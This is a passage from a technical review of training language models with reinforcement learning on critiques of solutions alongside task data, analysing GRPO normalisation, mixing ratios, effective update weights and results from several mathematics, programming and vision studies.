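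The format-only model averaged 54.72 with the judging benchmarks included. Without them, format training accounts for about 0.3 of the 2.7 points that critique training added. It contributes most in image reasoning, with 0.7 of 2.6 points, and nothing on general visual questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding correct verdicts. This is stronger evidence about the source of the gains than either mathematics study provides.

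However, the control doesn't show that perception was the cause, because the large gain on general visual questions would fit either better perception or more careful reasoning about images. The control also received less training than it appears to have, because a group in which every output follows the template has no effect on the policy. A model that quickly masters the format therefore soon stops learning, whereas the verdict reward kept producing differences within groups for much longer.

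Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so a control that rewards verdicts at random would be worth running. It would still update the policy, but without teaching it to judge. Results with other starting models are somewhat reassuring. Critique-only RL raised Llama-3.2-11B-Vision by 1.2 points across 20 benchmarks that include no judging tests, though two of the 20 account for more than half of the increase. Two versions of MiMo-VL, a model already strong at reasoning, gained about 0.9 and 1.1 points outside judging.

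ThinkLite is a strong baseline. Wang and colleagues also tested three models trained on visual tasks from the same starting point, which average between 53.6 and 55.6 when the judging benchmarks are excluded. Critique-only RL beat all three and came within 0.3 points of ThinkLite. The four baselines used different data and amounts of training, and the comparison does not control for either.

The length of training also mattered. Solving and judging improved together for roughly the first 200 steps. Solving then peaked at about step 350 and began to decline, while judging fluctuated. The researchers suggest overfitting as the cause. A developer who watches only the judging score could miss when further critique training starts to make solving worse.

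### Worse than what?

The table compares the critique-only models' scores with their starting scores and with those from task-only RL, and lists any tests of other abilities. Differences are in percentage points and are positive where the critique-only model did better.

| Study and starting model | Against the model before RL | Against task-only RL | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | +6.7 | −8.4 | not tested |
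| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | +8.4 | −18.7 | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6.2 | −18.4 | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +5.1 | −10.4 | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | +5.8 | −17.8 | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | about +2 | +1.5 | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | about +6 | +1.0 | not tested |
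| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | about +4 to +5 | −0.5 | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | +2.7 | −0.3 | two computer-use tests, slightly up |

No model in the table fell below its starting score, so the claim that critique-only RL damages problem solving depends on the programming experiment, where the score dropped by 0.3 points. Critique-only RL does score lower than task-only RL, but the gap is large only in the work of Yang and colleagues.

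The last column is nearly empty because none of the three studies used IFEval or a similar test of instruction following, where the damage from imitating critiques was clearest. The nearest evidence comes from two tests in which a model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Critique-only RL raised Qwen-2.5-VL-7B from 2.7 to 3.5 on one and from 14.0 to 16.3 on the other, while ThinkLite scored zero on the first. These scores are too low to be strong evidence, but they don't suggest that training on critiques narrowed the model more than training on tasks did.

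### Why the studies disagree

Across the table, critiques yield gains of about 2 to 8 points, while the gains from task-only RL range from almost nothing to 27 points. Most of the difference between results therefore comes from the task-only baseline, which depends on how much a model could still learn from practice in solving problems.

The two mathematics studies share four benchmarks, so their 7B models can be compared. Yang and colleagues' model averaged 32.6 on these benchmarks before RL, 48.4 after task-only RL and 39.5 after critique-only RL. Chen and colleagues' task-only and critique-only models both averaged about 49.8. Task-only RL therefore reached nearly the same level in both studies, despite very different starting points. Critique-only RL reached that level only in Chen and colleagues' study, where the model was already close to it before RL.

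Starting from an instruction-tuned model is not enough to close the gap between critique-only and task-only RL. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MATH-500 score rose from 48.2 to 72.3 under task-only RL but only to 55.6 under critique-only RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at about 73.7 on the same benchmark, which left little room for either method to improve it. Remaining room for improvement predicts the results better than whether a model is base or instruction-tuned. The studies also differ because Yang and colleagues gave all their models a supervised critique stage, so a clean experiment would run their recipe without that stage on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Chen and colleagues' recipe on the base model.

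Practice on almost any checkable problem may also help a little. In *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, 59 GRPO updates on logic and assignment puzzles, with no questions from the mathematics benchmarks, raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score by 2.0 points on AMC23 and by less than one point on each AIME. Critique training raised the same model's AMC23 score by about 10 points by the rough comparison above, but it also ran for many more steps, so some of its gain could come from practice on checkable problems in general.

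The source of the candidate solutions is a less convincing explanation, because the evidence conflicts. The study with the large gap used fixed solutions and Chen and colleagues used self-generated ones, which might suggest that judging its own mistakes improves a model's problem solving more. But Yang and colleagues found that critique-only training was much less effective with self-generated solutions, and Wang and colleagues came close to task-only RL using fixed ones.

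Selection of problems may matter more than who wrote the solutions. Chen and colleagues dropped every problem that the policy failed on all eight attempts before they built the critique batch. In task-only GRPO, those problems take up places in the batch but provide no learning signal. If a small model solves a typical problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight contain no right answer ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$). This could be one reason task-only RL achieved so little at 1.5B. The critique-only run also had to generate solutions before starting on the critiques, so each update needed more computation.

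Label balance cannot explain the difference between the mathematics studies, because both used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

Answer length may account for part of it. Yang and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens in training, and Chen and colleagues limited them to 10,240. Chen and colleagues' task-only 7B model averaged 7,053 tokens on AIME24. If the answers it finished averaged 4,000 tokens, nearly half of its attempts must have reached the limit, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. The critique-only model averaged 1,575 tokens, so it can seldom have reached the limit. But the task-only model used almost as many tokens on AIME25 as on AIME24 and clearly beat the critique-only model there, so its long answers were not simply a handicap. Scoring both models again with a higher limit would show how many points they lost to unfinished answers.

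Subject matter explains little of the difference in results, since the two mathematics studies drew on the same problem set and reached opposite results, and the image study's result agreed with one of them. Subject matter may still affect which skills transfer. Critiquing a mathematics solution often requires deriving the answer, and critiquing an image description requires looking at the image, but a critic can judge a program correctly without writing any code. This difference would fit the weak result on long library programs in the programming experiment, though no one has tested the explanation.

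The studies use different output templates, and the effect of this difference is worth testing separately. Wang and colleagues used the same template for verdicts and solutions, with reasoning between tags followed by a boxed result, so every critique gave the model practice in the format used at evaluation. The critiques of Yang and colleagues end with the word "Conclusion" and a verdict, which is of no use in a solution, and their critique-only models fell much further behind.

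A format shift alone is unlikely to have caused that gap. If the critique-only 7B model could solve problems as well as the task-only model but sometimes failed to give a usable answer, it would have to fail on about 7% of the problems it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 14% in MATH-500 and 23% in OlympiadBench. Such failures could become more common as answers get longer, but a difference in solving ability is a simpler explanation. Repeating the experiment with "right" or "wrong" in a box, and counting the answers that a script cannot read, would show how much the ending matters.

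## From the share of examples to the share of the update

When critiques are mixed with task data, their share of the examples (the mixing ratio) can differ from their share of the change in the model's parameters (the effective weight). Each batch that Ruan and colleagues used contained about 26 critique prompts and 102 tasks. All the outputs from a batch contribute to one update, but not equally.

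### Groups with equal rewards

When all eight critiques of a program earn the same reward, they provide no learning signal. If each critique reaches the right verdict with probability $p$, independently of the others, this happens with probability

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

which is 0.8% at $p=0.5$, 43% at 0.9 and 66% at 0.95. The better the policy judges, the fewer critique prompts it learns from.

Call a group live if its rewards differ. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the squared advantages in a live group of eight always add up to eight, so counting live groups gives a reasonable first estimate of influence. Let $m$ be the mixing ratio, and $L_c$ and $L_t$ the shares of critique groups and task groups that are live. The estimated effective weight is

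$$w = \frac{m\,L_c}{m\,L_c + (1-m)\,L_t}$$

This assumes that a live critique group moves the parameters as much as a live task group does.

$L_t$ depends on how the problems vary in difficulty. The untrained 4B model solved 43.7% of Ruan and colleagues' training problems on the first attempt, and 49.1% at least once in two attempts. This means two attempts at the same problem had different outcomes only about 11% of the time, compared with 49% if all problems were equally hard. The model therefore almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others. A beta distribution, a standard curve for success rates that vary, fits the one-attempt and two-attempt rates. It predicts that the model would solve 53.5% of the problems at least once in four attempts, close to the measured 53.0%. It also implies that eight attempts would all succeed on about 30% of the problems, all fail on 43%,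 and have mixed results on 27%.

With all-or-nothing scoring, only that 27% of task groups would be live. Ruan and colleagues gave partial credit, so eight failed programs can earn different rewards and form a live group, whereas eight wrong verdicts always earn the same reward. Partial credit could therefore raise the live share of task groups to about 70%, excluding only the problems that all eight programs solve. The table shows the estimated effective weight of critiques at a mixing ratio of 20%.

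| Judging accuracy | All task groups live | 70% of task groups live | 27% of task groups live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 26% | 48% |
| 80% | 17% | 23% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 17% | 35% |
| 95% | 8% | 11% | 24% |

If the policy judged 80% of the programs correctly at the start, critiques probably made up more than a fifth of the update. That share would have fallen by about half as accuracy rose to 95%, even if the dataset stayed the same. Ruan and colleagues don't report judging accuracy during training, so it is unclear which row applies. They measured solving on the untrained model, and training changes the success rates. Sampling more randomly would also make more groups live.

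Real candidates differ in difficulty too, which lowers the critiques' share further. The probability that all rewards in a group are equal, $p^8+(1-p)^8$, is convex in $p$, so for a given average accuracy, such groups are rarest when every candidate is equally hard to judge. If a policy always judges the same 90% of candidates correctly and always misjudges the rest, it has no live critique groups.

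### Scaling the rewards of a whole group

If GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, the factor of 0.8 that Ruan and colleagues applied to critique rewards in their first training phase has no effect. Multiplying every reward in a group by a positive number $c$ multiplies both the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ by $c$, so

$$A_i' = \frac{c\,r_i - c\,\mu}{c\,\sigma} = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma} = A_i$$

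In the earlier example with six correct critiques out of eight, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 whether a correct verdict earns 1 or 0.8. Software usually adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the reward's scale cancels almost, but not exactly. Mroueh analyses a version with the denominator $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the factor of 0.8 changes the advantages of eight verdicts by less than one part in 10,000.

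The same cancellation makes graded rewards cruder than they look. If one program passes one of 24 tests and the other seven programs pass none, that program gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get for passing all 24.

The Critique-Coder paper states GRPO's objective but gives no formula for the advantage, so it is unclear whether the 0.8 had any effect. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a documentation page for a widely used training framework, lists a setting that turns the division off as part of a variant called Dr. GRPO. Without the division, a critique's advantage shrinks to 0.8 times its size, and a nominal share of 20% becomes $0.16/0.96$, or about 17%. The critiques' influence also falls faster as judging improves. When accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the expected sum of squared advantages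 in a critique group falls by 64%, compared with 43% with the division.

Software can also subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *grpo series*, a documentation page for another framework, AReaL, lists these settings for an algorithm called LitePPO. The factor of 0.8 has an effect there too, because critiques and programs are divided by the same number. You can't tell from the name GRPO which version a team used, since AReaL's page lists batch-level settings for GRPO itself, while the formula in *DeepSeekMath* uses only the outputs for one prompt.

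### Pooled groups

Yang and colleagues give a correct critique a reward of 0.7 and a correct answer a reward of 1. They write that answers and critiques are "mixed into the same group" before GRPO computes advantages, but they don't specify which answers share a group with which critiques.

For example, a pool might contain eight answers, one of them correct, and eight critiques, six of them correct. The 16 rewards then have a mean of 0.325 and a standard deviation of 0.375.

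| Output | Advantage in separate groups | Advantage in a pooled group |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +2.65 | +1.80 |
| Wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.87 |
| Correct verdict | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| Incorrect verdict | −1.73 | −0.87 |

In the pooled group, the critiques' advantages add up to about +4.3 and the answers' to −4.3. It looks as if training would favour judging over solving, but on average it does not. The pooled mean acts as a baseline, a number $b$ that GRPO subtracts from every reward. For any prompt $x$, the average effect of subtracting it is proportional to

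$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt add up to 1, so no update can raise them all. During training, the prompt, not the policy, determines whether the task is solving or judging. A shared baseline therefore can't by itself produce the bias toward judging that Ruan and colleagues proposed.

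The proof assumes that $b$ is independent of the output, but in GRPO the mean includes each output's own reward. With 16 outputs, this shrinks the expected update by a sixteenth for both answers and critiques. Clipping and random variation in the standard deviation also make the result approximate.

Pooling adds noise. Suppose all eight critiques are correct and one of the eight answers is right. In a group of their own, the critiques would have no effect on the update. In the pooled group, each critique gets an advantage of about +0.78, so training reinforces whatever wording the policy happened to sample. These effects cancel out over many batches, but they can disturb a single update.

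The shared divisor, however, changes the average update. In the pooled group, the gap between a correct and an incorrect verdict is 1.87, which is 0.7 times the gap of 2.67 between a right and a wrong answer. In separate groups, the 0.7 cancels, and the gaps (2.31 and 3.02) depend only on how evenly each group splits between right and wrong.

Two other experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that reward scale did matter in their runs. In one, they rewarded the two kinds of correct verdict unequally, with 0.8 and 0.6. All critiques of one candidate share the same correct verdict, so if these critiques form their own group, the correct ones all earn 0.8 or all earn 0.6, and dividing by the group's standard deviation erases the difference. The trained model should then have behaved as before, but its verdicts became stricter or more lenient as intended on all five test sets. Adjusting the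 rewards for label imbalance should also have had no effect, for the same reason, yet it improved judging by 2.5 points. Chance could explain that single improvement, but is less likely to explain shifts in both expected directions. Their software probably used a shared divisor or none, in which case the 0.7 did reduce the weight of critiques.

Yang and colleagues' mixing ratio may also have changed during training. Their filter yields a pair of critique prompts for about 41% of problems when each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If training used every pair, critique prompts would make up 45% of all prompts. At a 45% chance of success, that share would be 65%. They don't report how many critique prompts they drew at each step, so the real ratio could have been steadier.

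### Long solutions and short critiques

Ruan and colleagues present the form of GRPO that first averages over the tokens in each output. A short critique therefore has the same weight as a long program, and each token in the critique has more weight than each token in the program. Other implementations average over all the tokens in the batch. RLinf's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, documentation for a third framework, uses this "token-mean" method in an example configuration for mathematics.

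With per-token averaging, longer outputs have more influence. If critiques make up 20% of the outputs and are half as long as solutions, they contain $0.1/0.9$, or 11%, of the tokens. If they are a quarter as long, they contain 6%. Solutions in the programming experiment were long, so the critiques may have been much shorter, but Ruan and colleagues don't report the critiques' length.

Per-output averaging penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. verl's page cites a claim that GRPO therefore produces artificially long outputs, especially wrong ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed constant instead of each output's length. In a mixture, this also reduces the influence of short critiques. Dr. GRPO leaves out the standard deviation too, so reward factors such as 0.8 start to affect the update. Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO can therefore change the effective weight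 considerably, even with the same dataset.

### A weight on the loss

A more direct way to control the balance is to put a weight on the critique part of the loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Solving to Verifying*, do this in an algorithm called GRPO-Verif. For each problem, the policy writes $n$ solutions $y_i$ and then one verification $v_i$ of each. Leaving out clipping, training increases

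$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}A_i \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{|v_i|}\sum_{t}\hat\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i\right]$$

Here $|y_i|$ and $|v_i|$ are lengths in tokens, and the symbols with hats are the probability ratios and advantages of the verifications. GRPO's normalisation doesn't cancel $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ multiplies the advantage afterwards. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2. Half of the outputs are verifications, but their nominal share of the loss is $0.2/1.2$, about 17%. Ruan and colleagues' 20% mixture has a similar nominal share, although its mixing ratio looks much lower.

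Solutions and verifications both earn +1 when correct, −1 when incorrect and −1.5 when they contain no usable answer. The algorithm normalises rewards for solutions and verifications separately, but it compares the verifications of eight different solutions with one another, so a correct verdict on an easy candidate can raise the baseline for a verdict on a hard one. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the result a "loose estimator" of the advantage. As in the pooled groups above, the shared baseline mostly adds noise and doesn't correct an excess of wrong candidates.

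They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 6,000 problems from DAPO-Math-17k. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Skill and training | AMC23 | MATH | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving, untrained | 27.5 | 52.7 | 11.0 | 21.0 | 28.1 |
| Solving, GRPO | 45.0 | 63.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 38.4 |
| Solving, GRPO-Verif | 45.0 | 63.2 | 18.8 | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| Verifying, untrained | 12.5 | 26.4 | 10.3 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
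| Verifying, GRPO | 25.0 | 57.7 | 21.0 | 27.7 | 32.9 |
| Verifying, GRPO-Verif | 40.0 | 60.7 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 37.1 |

Solving accuracy was practically the same with and without the verification term. GRPO-Verif uses more computation to add verifications without removing any problems, so the policy kept all its practice at solving. The experiment therefore suggests that adding a small amount of critique training does no harm, but it doesn't show what happens when critiques replace tasks.

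The gain in verifying is much weaker evidence than the averages suggest. Almost all of the gain comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so the rise from 25% to 40% means six more correct verdicts. The average on the other three benchmarks rose by just 0.7 points.

The verifying scores are also oddly low, since random right-or-wrong verdicts would be correct half the time. After training with GRPO-Verif, they are close to the solving scores on every benchmark. This would happen if the models were judging their own test solutions and approved almost all of them, but the paper does not specify whose solutions they judged. Rejecting all of their own solutions would give an average score of 61.5%. Missing verdicts could also explain the low scores. Either way, the paper would need to report separate accuracies for right and wrong solutions to show that the model had learned to tell them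 apart.

Wang, Liu and colleagues present the adjustable weight as a way to study systematically how verification affects both skills. But they report results for only one value, so we can't tell from their work whether 0.2 is better than 0.1 or 1.

### Unequal gradients

Even with equal counts, advantages and lengths, two kinds of task can move the parameters by different amounts. An output's contribution to the gradient (the direction and size of the update) is its advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability, and the size of the log-probability gradient varies between tasks. Wu, Samanta and colleagues at Meta measured this difference in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025). They trained three instruction-tuned models with GRPO on two mixtures of tasks, drawing equally often from each task. One mixture combined programming, the number puzzle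 Countdown, mathematics and questions about financial documents. The other combined simple arithmetic with two sets of harder mathematics problems.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient, or about 3.9 times in unsquared length. In the mathematics-only set, the squared length of the arithmetic gradient reached 33 times that of the other problems, or about 5.7 times in unsquared length. Larger gradients did not mean more learning. Programming had the largest gradients but some of the smallest improvements in reward, and arithmetic gradients stayed comparatively large after the model had stopped improving much at arithmetic.

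The researchers tested whether the size of the advantages, the average reward or the length of prompts and responses explained the differences in gradient size between tasks. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but none of these quantities predicted which tasks would have larger gradients. Estimating effective weight from live groups is therefore only a starting point, since live groups from different tasks can differ greatly in their influence on the update.

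Wu, Samanta and colleagues did not test critiques, but their factor of 3.9 gives an idea of the possible effect. If a critique's gradient were typically 3.9 times as long as a task's, a mixing ratio of 20% would mean an effective weight of about 49%. If it were 3.9 times shorter, the effective weight would be about 6%. This calculation adds the gradients' lengths and ignores their directions, which can reinforce or oppose each other. Still, the range is wider than the one from changes in judging accuracy. A developer who copies the 20% from the ratio comparison in the programming experiment may end up with a very different effective weight.

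A developer could measure the critique data's share of the update fairly easily by computing the gradients of the critique examples and the task examples separately every hundred steps or so, and recording their lengths and the angle between them. Neither Ruan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report these measurements.

A large gradient is no reason to give a task more training. Wu, Samanta and colleagues tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger. Average test accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth. They conclude that gradient size is a poor guide to how much a model can still learn from a task, but not that the method is always harmful. They also proposed the opposite remedy, shrinking large gradients, but didn't test it.

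### Adaptive ratios

A fixed mixing ratio can't respond to these changes, so some researchers adjust the proportions during training. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, developed a method that protects the weakest task. They gave each task $k$ a weight $z_k$, with the weights adding up to 1, and a signal

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$$

where $J_k$ is the task's current reward, $I_k$ its recent improvement and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Tasks whose signal is below the weighted average gain weight, and the others lose it.

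The GRPO loss can't identify the weakest task, because it can be zero both when every output is right and when every output is wrong. When the task weights depended on rewards alone, nearly all the weight moved to the worst task and stayed there until another task became worse, so the other tasks contributed little to the update. Including each task's recent improvement reduces this effect, because a weak task that is already improving needs less extra weight.

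If a mixture has 20% critiques and the average reward is 0.9 for verdicts and 0.4 for programs, the weighted average reward is 0.5. With $\lambda$ and the step size set to 1, and ignoring recent improvement, the method lowers the critiques' unnormalised score by $0.2\times(0.9-0.5)=0.08$ and raises the tasks' score by the same amount. This reduces the critiques' weight from 20% to 17.6%.

New weights have little effect if most groups of the favoured task have equal rewards. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples replacements, but this shifts the batch toward whichever task has more live groups, meaning groups with unequal rewards. In the example with 95% judging accuracy and 70% of task groups live, only 11% of the filtered batch would be critiques. Ramesh and colleagues instead keep sampling until the live groups match the intended proportions. To get about 26 live critique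 groups and 102 live task groups at 90% judging accuracy, a developer would need roughly 45 critique prompts and 146 tasks, about 50% more prompts than the original batch of 128. The extra sampling corrects for groups with equal rewards but not for unequal gradients.

On sets of three and nine reasoning tasks, the method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over standard GRPO and by 6 points over DAPO, while average accuracy stayed competitive. With three tasks, it needed half as many steps to reach 50% on the worst one. The smaller lead over DAPO suggests that discarding groups with equal rewards, as DAPO does, already helps a good deal. The tasks included puzzles, science questions and mathematics, but no critiques.

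If the method were applied to critiques, the rewards for verdicts and programs would not be on the same scale. A policy that guesses every verdict earns 0.5 on a balanced set, while one that writes random programs earns close to 0. With average rewards of 0.75 for verdicts and 0.6 for programs, judging looks like the stronger skill. But if the rewards are rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1, judging is weaker, at 0.5 compared with about 0.6 for programming.

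The choice of scale can change the ratio substantially. *AdNanny* (2026), which presents a language model for advertising tasks, uses a simpler rule in supervised training. It sets each task's weight in proportion to the task's shortfall (1 minus its validation score), raised to a power of at least 1. With a power of 1, judging accuracy of 90% and solving accuracy of 60%, critiques would get $0.1/0.5$, or 20%, of the weight. Correcting the judging score for guessing lowers it to 80%, which raises the critiques' share of the weight to 33%.

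## Mixing, alternating or training in stages

A developer can combine critique data and task data in every update, alternate between them, or finish training on one before starting the other. In four studies, models trained on both in every update solved problems better than models trained with RL on task data alone, although some of the gains were tiny. In two others, simply combining the data gave mixed or worse results, and training on the two kinds at least partly at separate times worked better.

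### Both kinds of data in every update

RISE (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, But Verify*) adds a small batch of critiques to ordinary training. Each step has four parts.

1. The policy writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 mathematics problems. A script gives 1 for a right answer in a box, −0.5 for a wrong answer in a box and −1 for an answer without a box.
2. The program picks 128 of these solutions and puts each into a critique prompt, which states the scoring rule and asks the policy to predict the score.
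3. The policy writes eight critiques of each solution. The script rewards them by the same rule, with the true score as the right answer.
4. A single update uses all the solutions and critiques.

Critique prompts make up 128 of 1,152 prompts, a mixing ratio of 11%. Training uses PPO, so a second model predicts rewards for both kinds of prompt. The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 base models on 8,523 problems and compared them with models trained the same way without critiques. The table gives average percent accuracy on five benchmarks. In the judging tests, each model assessed its own solutions. The last column shows the score a judge would get by calling all the mixed model's solutions wrong, assuming each had a boxed answer.

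| Model | Solving: task-only | Solving: mixed | Judging: task-only | Judging: mixed | Always "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

Almost all of the gains in problem solving come from AMC23, which has 40 problems. Without it, the gains are 0.3 points or less at every model size. RISE therefore seems to have had little effect on problem solving.

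The task-only models' judging scores are close to their solving scores, which suggests that, as with GRPO-Verif, they approved nearly everything. The mixed models' large gains in judging are therefore gains over a weak baseline. On average, the mixed 1.5B model does no better than a judge that always answers "wrong". On the MATH benchmark, which resembles the training data, the mixed models clearly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The 1.5B model judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly there, while giving every solution the same verdict would have scored at most about 55%. On Minerva, however, the 7B model scored 48.6%, while calling every solution wrong would have scored about 65%.

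Liu and colleagues also varied the number of critique prompts from zero to the number of tasks, so critiques made up 0% to 50% of the mix. Unlike the ratio experiment in programming, this one kept all the tasks throughout. As the share of critiques grew, judging kept improving, while solving rose, dipped slightly and rose again. The sweep therefore shows no point at which critiques start to do harm.

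In another test, replacing the policy's current solutions with solutions from a finished task-only model left solving about the same but made judging much worse.

RISE also includes a rough check for whether models focus too much on judging. The researchers counted solutions containing words such as "verify" or "recheck". The share rose by about one percentage point in the two larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. Answers with these words were also correct more often than such answers from the task-only models, by 1.7 to 6.5 points. A word count can't show how much of an answer is assessment, but these results don't suggest that critiques displaced problem-solving at this ratio.

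### Recent solutions and a changing reward

In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues used GRPO and kept a buffer of solutions from the last few training steps. They drew each batch at random from the original problems and the buffer combined, so the mixing ratio depended on how many solutions the buffer held.

They trained two models with mixing and compared each with a task-only version. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.8% with mixing and 43.0% without. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning gained more, scoring 56.6% with mixing and 52.9% without, and it scored higher with mixing on four of the five benchmarks. The mixed 7B model judged its own MATH-500 solutions correctly 87.2% of the time. About 84% of those solutions were right, so approving all of them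 would have scored almost as well.

A plain right-or-wrong reward for verdicts had proved ineffective because correct solutions soon dominated the buffer, so the researchers made the reward depend on how many solutions to each problem were right. If $G_c$ of the $G$ solutions are right and $G_i$ are wrong, the judge receives $2G_i/G$ for recognising a right solution and $2G_c/G$ for catching a wrong one. When six of eight are right, these rewards are 0.5 and 1.5. A judge that always approves then averages $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$, and one that always rejects averages $0.25 \times 1.5 = 0.375$, so neither earns a higher reward.

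However, the GRPO formula in the paper should cancel most of this design's effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the reward. The exception is a problem whose eight solutions are all right or all wrong, because every verdict on them earns zero. Under that formula, the new reward only filters out these unanimous problems, as Yang and colleagues' filter also does. Either the improvement came from the filtering, or the software computed advantages differently from the formula.

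### The most consistent gains from mixing

Yang and colleagues drew critique prompts from a store of solutions that had passed their balancing filter, and updated the policy on new solutions and critiques together. They compared the trained model with task-only RL on solving and with critique-only RL on judging. The scores are average percentages across five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Solving: task-only | Solving: mixed | Judging: critique-only | Judging: mixed |
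|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 59.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4 | 43.2 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.7 | 33.9 | 57.0 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.8 | 56.0 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37.9 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

Mixing did better in 24 of the 25 solving comparisons and tied in the other. Gains of 2.2 to 2.8 points across five pairs of runs are unlikely to be due to chance, though a single gain of 2 to 3 points could be. The judging tests are balanced, so gains on them don't come from a preference for one verdict.

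The comparison's weakness is that the two methods used the same problems but different amounts of computation. The researchers acknowledge that their method converges more slowly than task-only RL and in effect trades computation for performance. The experiment shows that a developer with a limited supply of problems can get more out of them by adding critiques, but not that critiques are the best use of the extra computation.

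### Judging in pairs

*$V_1$*, the programming study that ran into empty solutions, controls for this. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) gave every run eight outputs per problem. The task-only run spent all eight on solutions, and the mixed run spent four on solutions and four on critiques of pairs of those solutions. Training increases

$$J_{\text{solve}} + \lambda J_{\text{pair}}$$

where $\lambda$ weights the part for judging pairs.

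Comparing programs in pairs makes it harder for a model to approve everything. When a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rated 16 programs for one problem separately, it gave 12 of them the top mark and chose one that exceeded the time limit on large inputs. When it compared the programs two at a time, it chose a faster, correct one.

After 150 steps on 24,000 programming problems, the mixed model solved more problems on the first attempt than the task-only model, leading by 2.9 points on one version of LiveCodeBench, 2.7 on a later version and 8.7 on CodeContests. On CodeContests, it also scored about 6 points higher than a model trained to judge programs one at a time. Giving the task-only run fewer solutions per problem and more training time did not improve it, so using fewer solutions per problem can't explain the mixed model's gain.

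Solving improved even though half of the outputs were critiques and the policy wrote no more outputs than in task-only RL. This is the best evidence that critiques can improve solving more than the solving attempts they replace. But the policy still attempted every problem, whereas Ruan and colleagues removed some problems from the task data. The result also comes from one starting model, and the large gain appears on only one of the three tests.

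### A solution and a verdict in one output

*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed the separate critique prompts. The policy reasons, gives its answer and then states whether that answer is correct, in one output. The reasoning, answer and verdict have separate tags, so a user who doesn't want the verdict can stop the output before it.

| Answer | Verdict on it | Reward |
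|---|---|---|
| right | "right" | 1 |
| right | "wrong" | 0.5 |
| wrong | "wrong" | 0.25 |
| wrong | "right" | 0 |

Outputs in the wrong format also earn 0. Deliberately giving a wrong answer and then judging it wrong earns only 0.25, and an honest attempt with an honest verdict earns at least that much on average. The policy therefore gains nothing on average by deliberately writing wrong solutions that are easy to judge. But the reward favours approval. If the policy estimates a probability $q$ that its answer is right, approving it earns $q$ on average and rejecting it earns $0.25 + 0.25q$, so approval earns more whenever $q$ is above one third.

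A shared reward also means that a wrong verdict counts against a correct solution. If all eight answers are right but two of the verdicts on them are wrong, those two outputs get an advantage of −1.73, and training makes their correct solutions less likely. Pan and colleagues see this coupling as a benefit because it pushes the policy to get both parts right. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) instead separates the advantages for the two parts, although its model also answers and then rates its own answer in one output.

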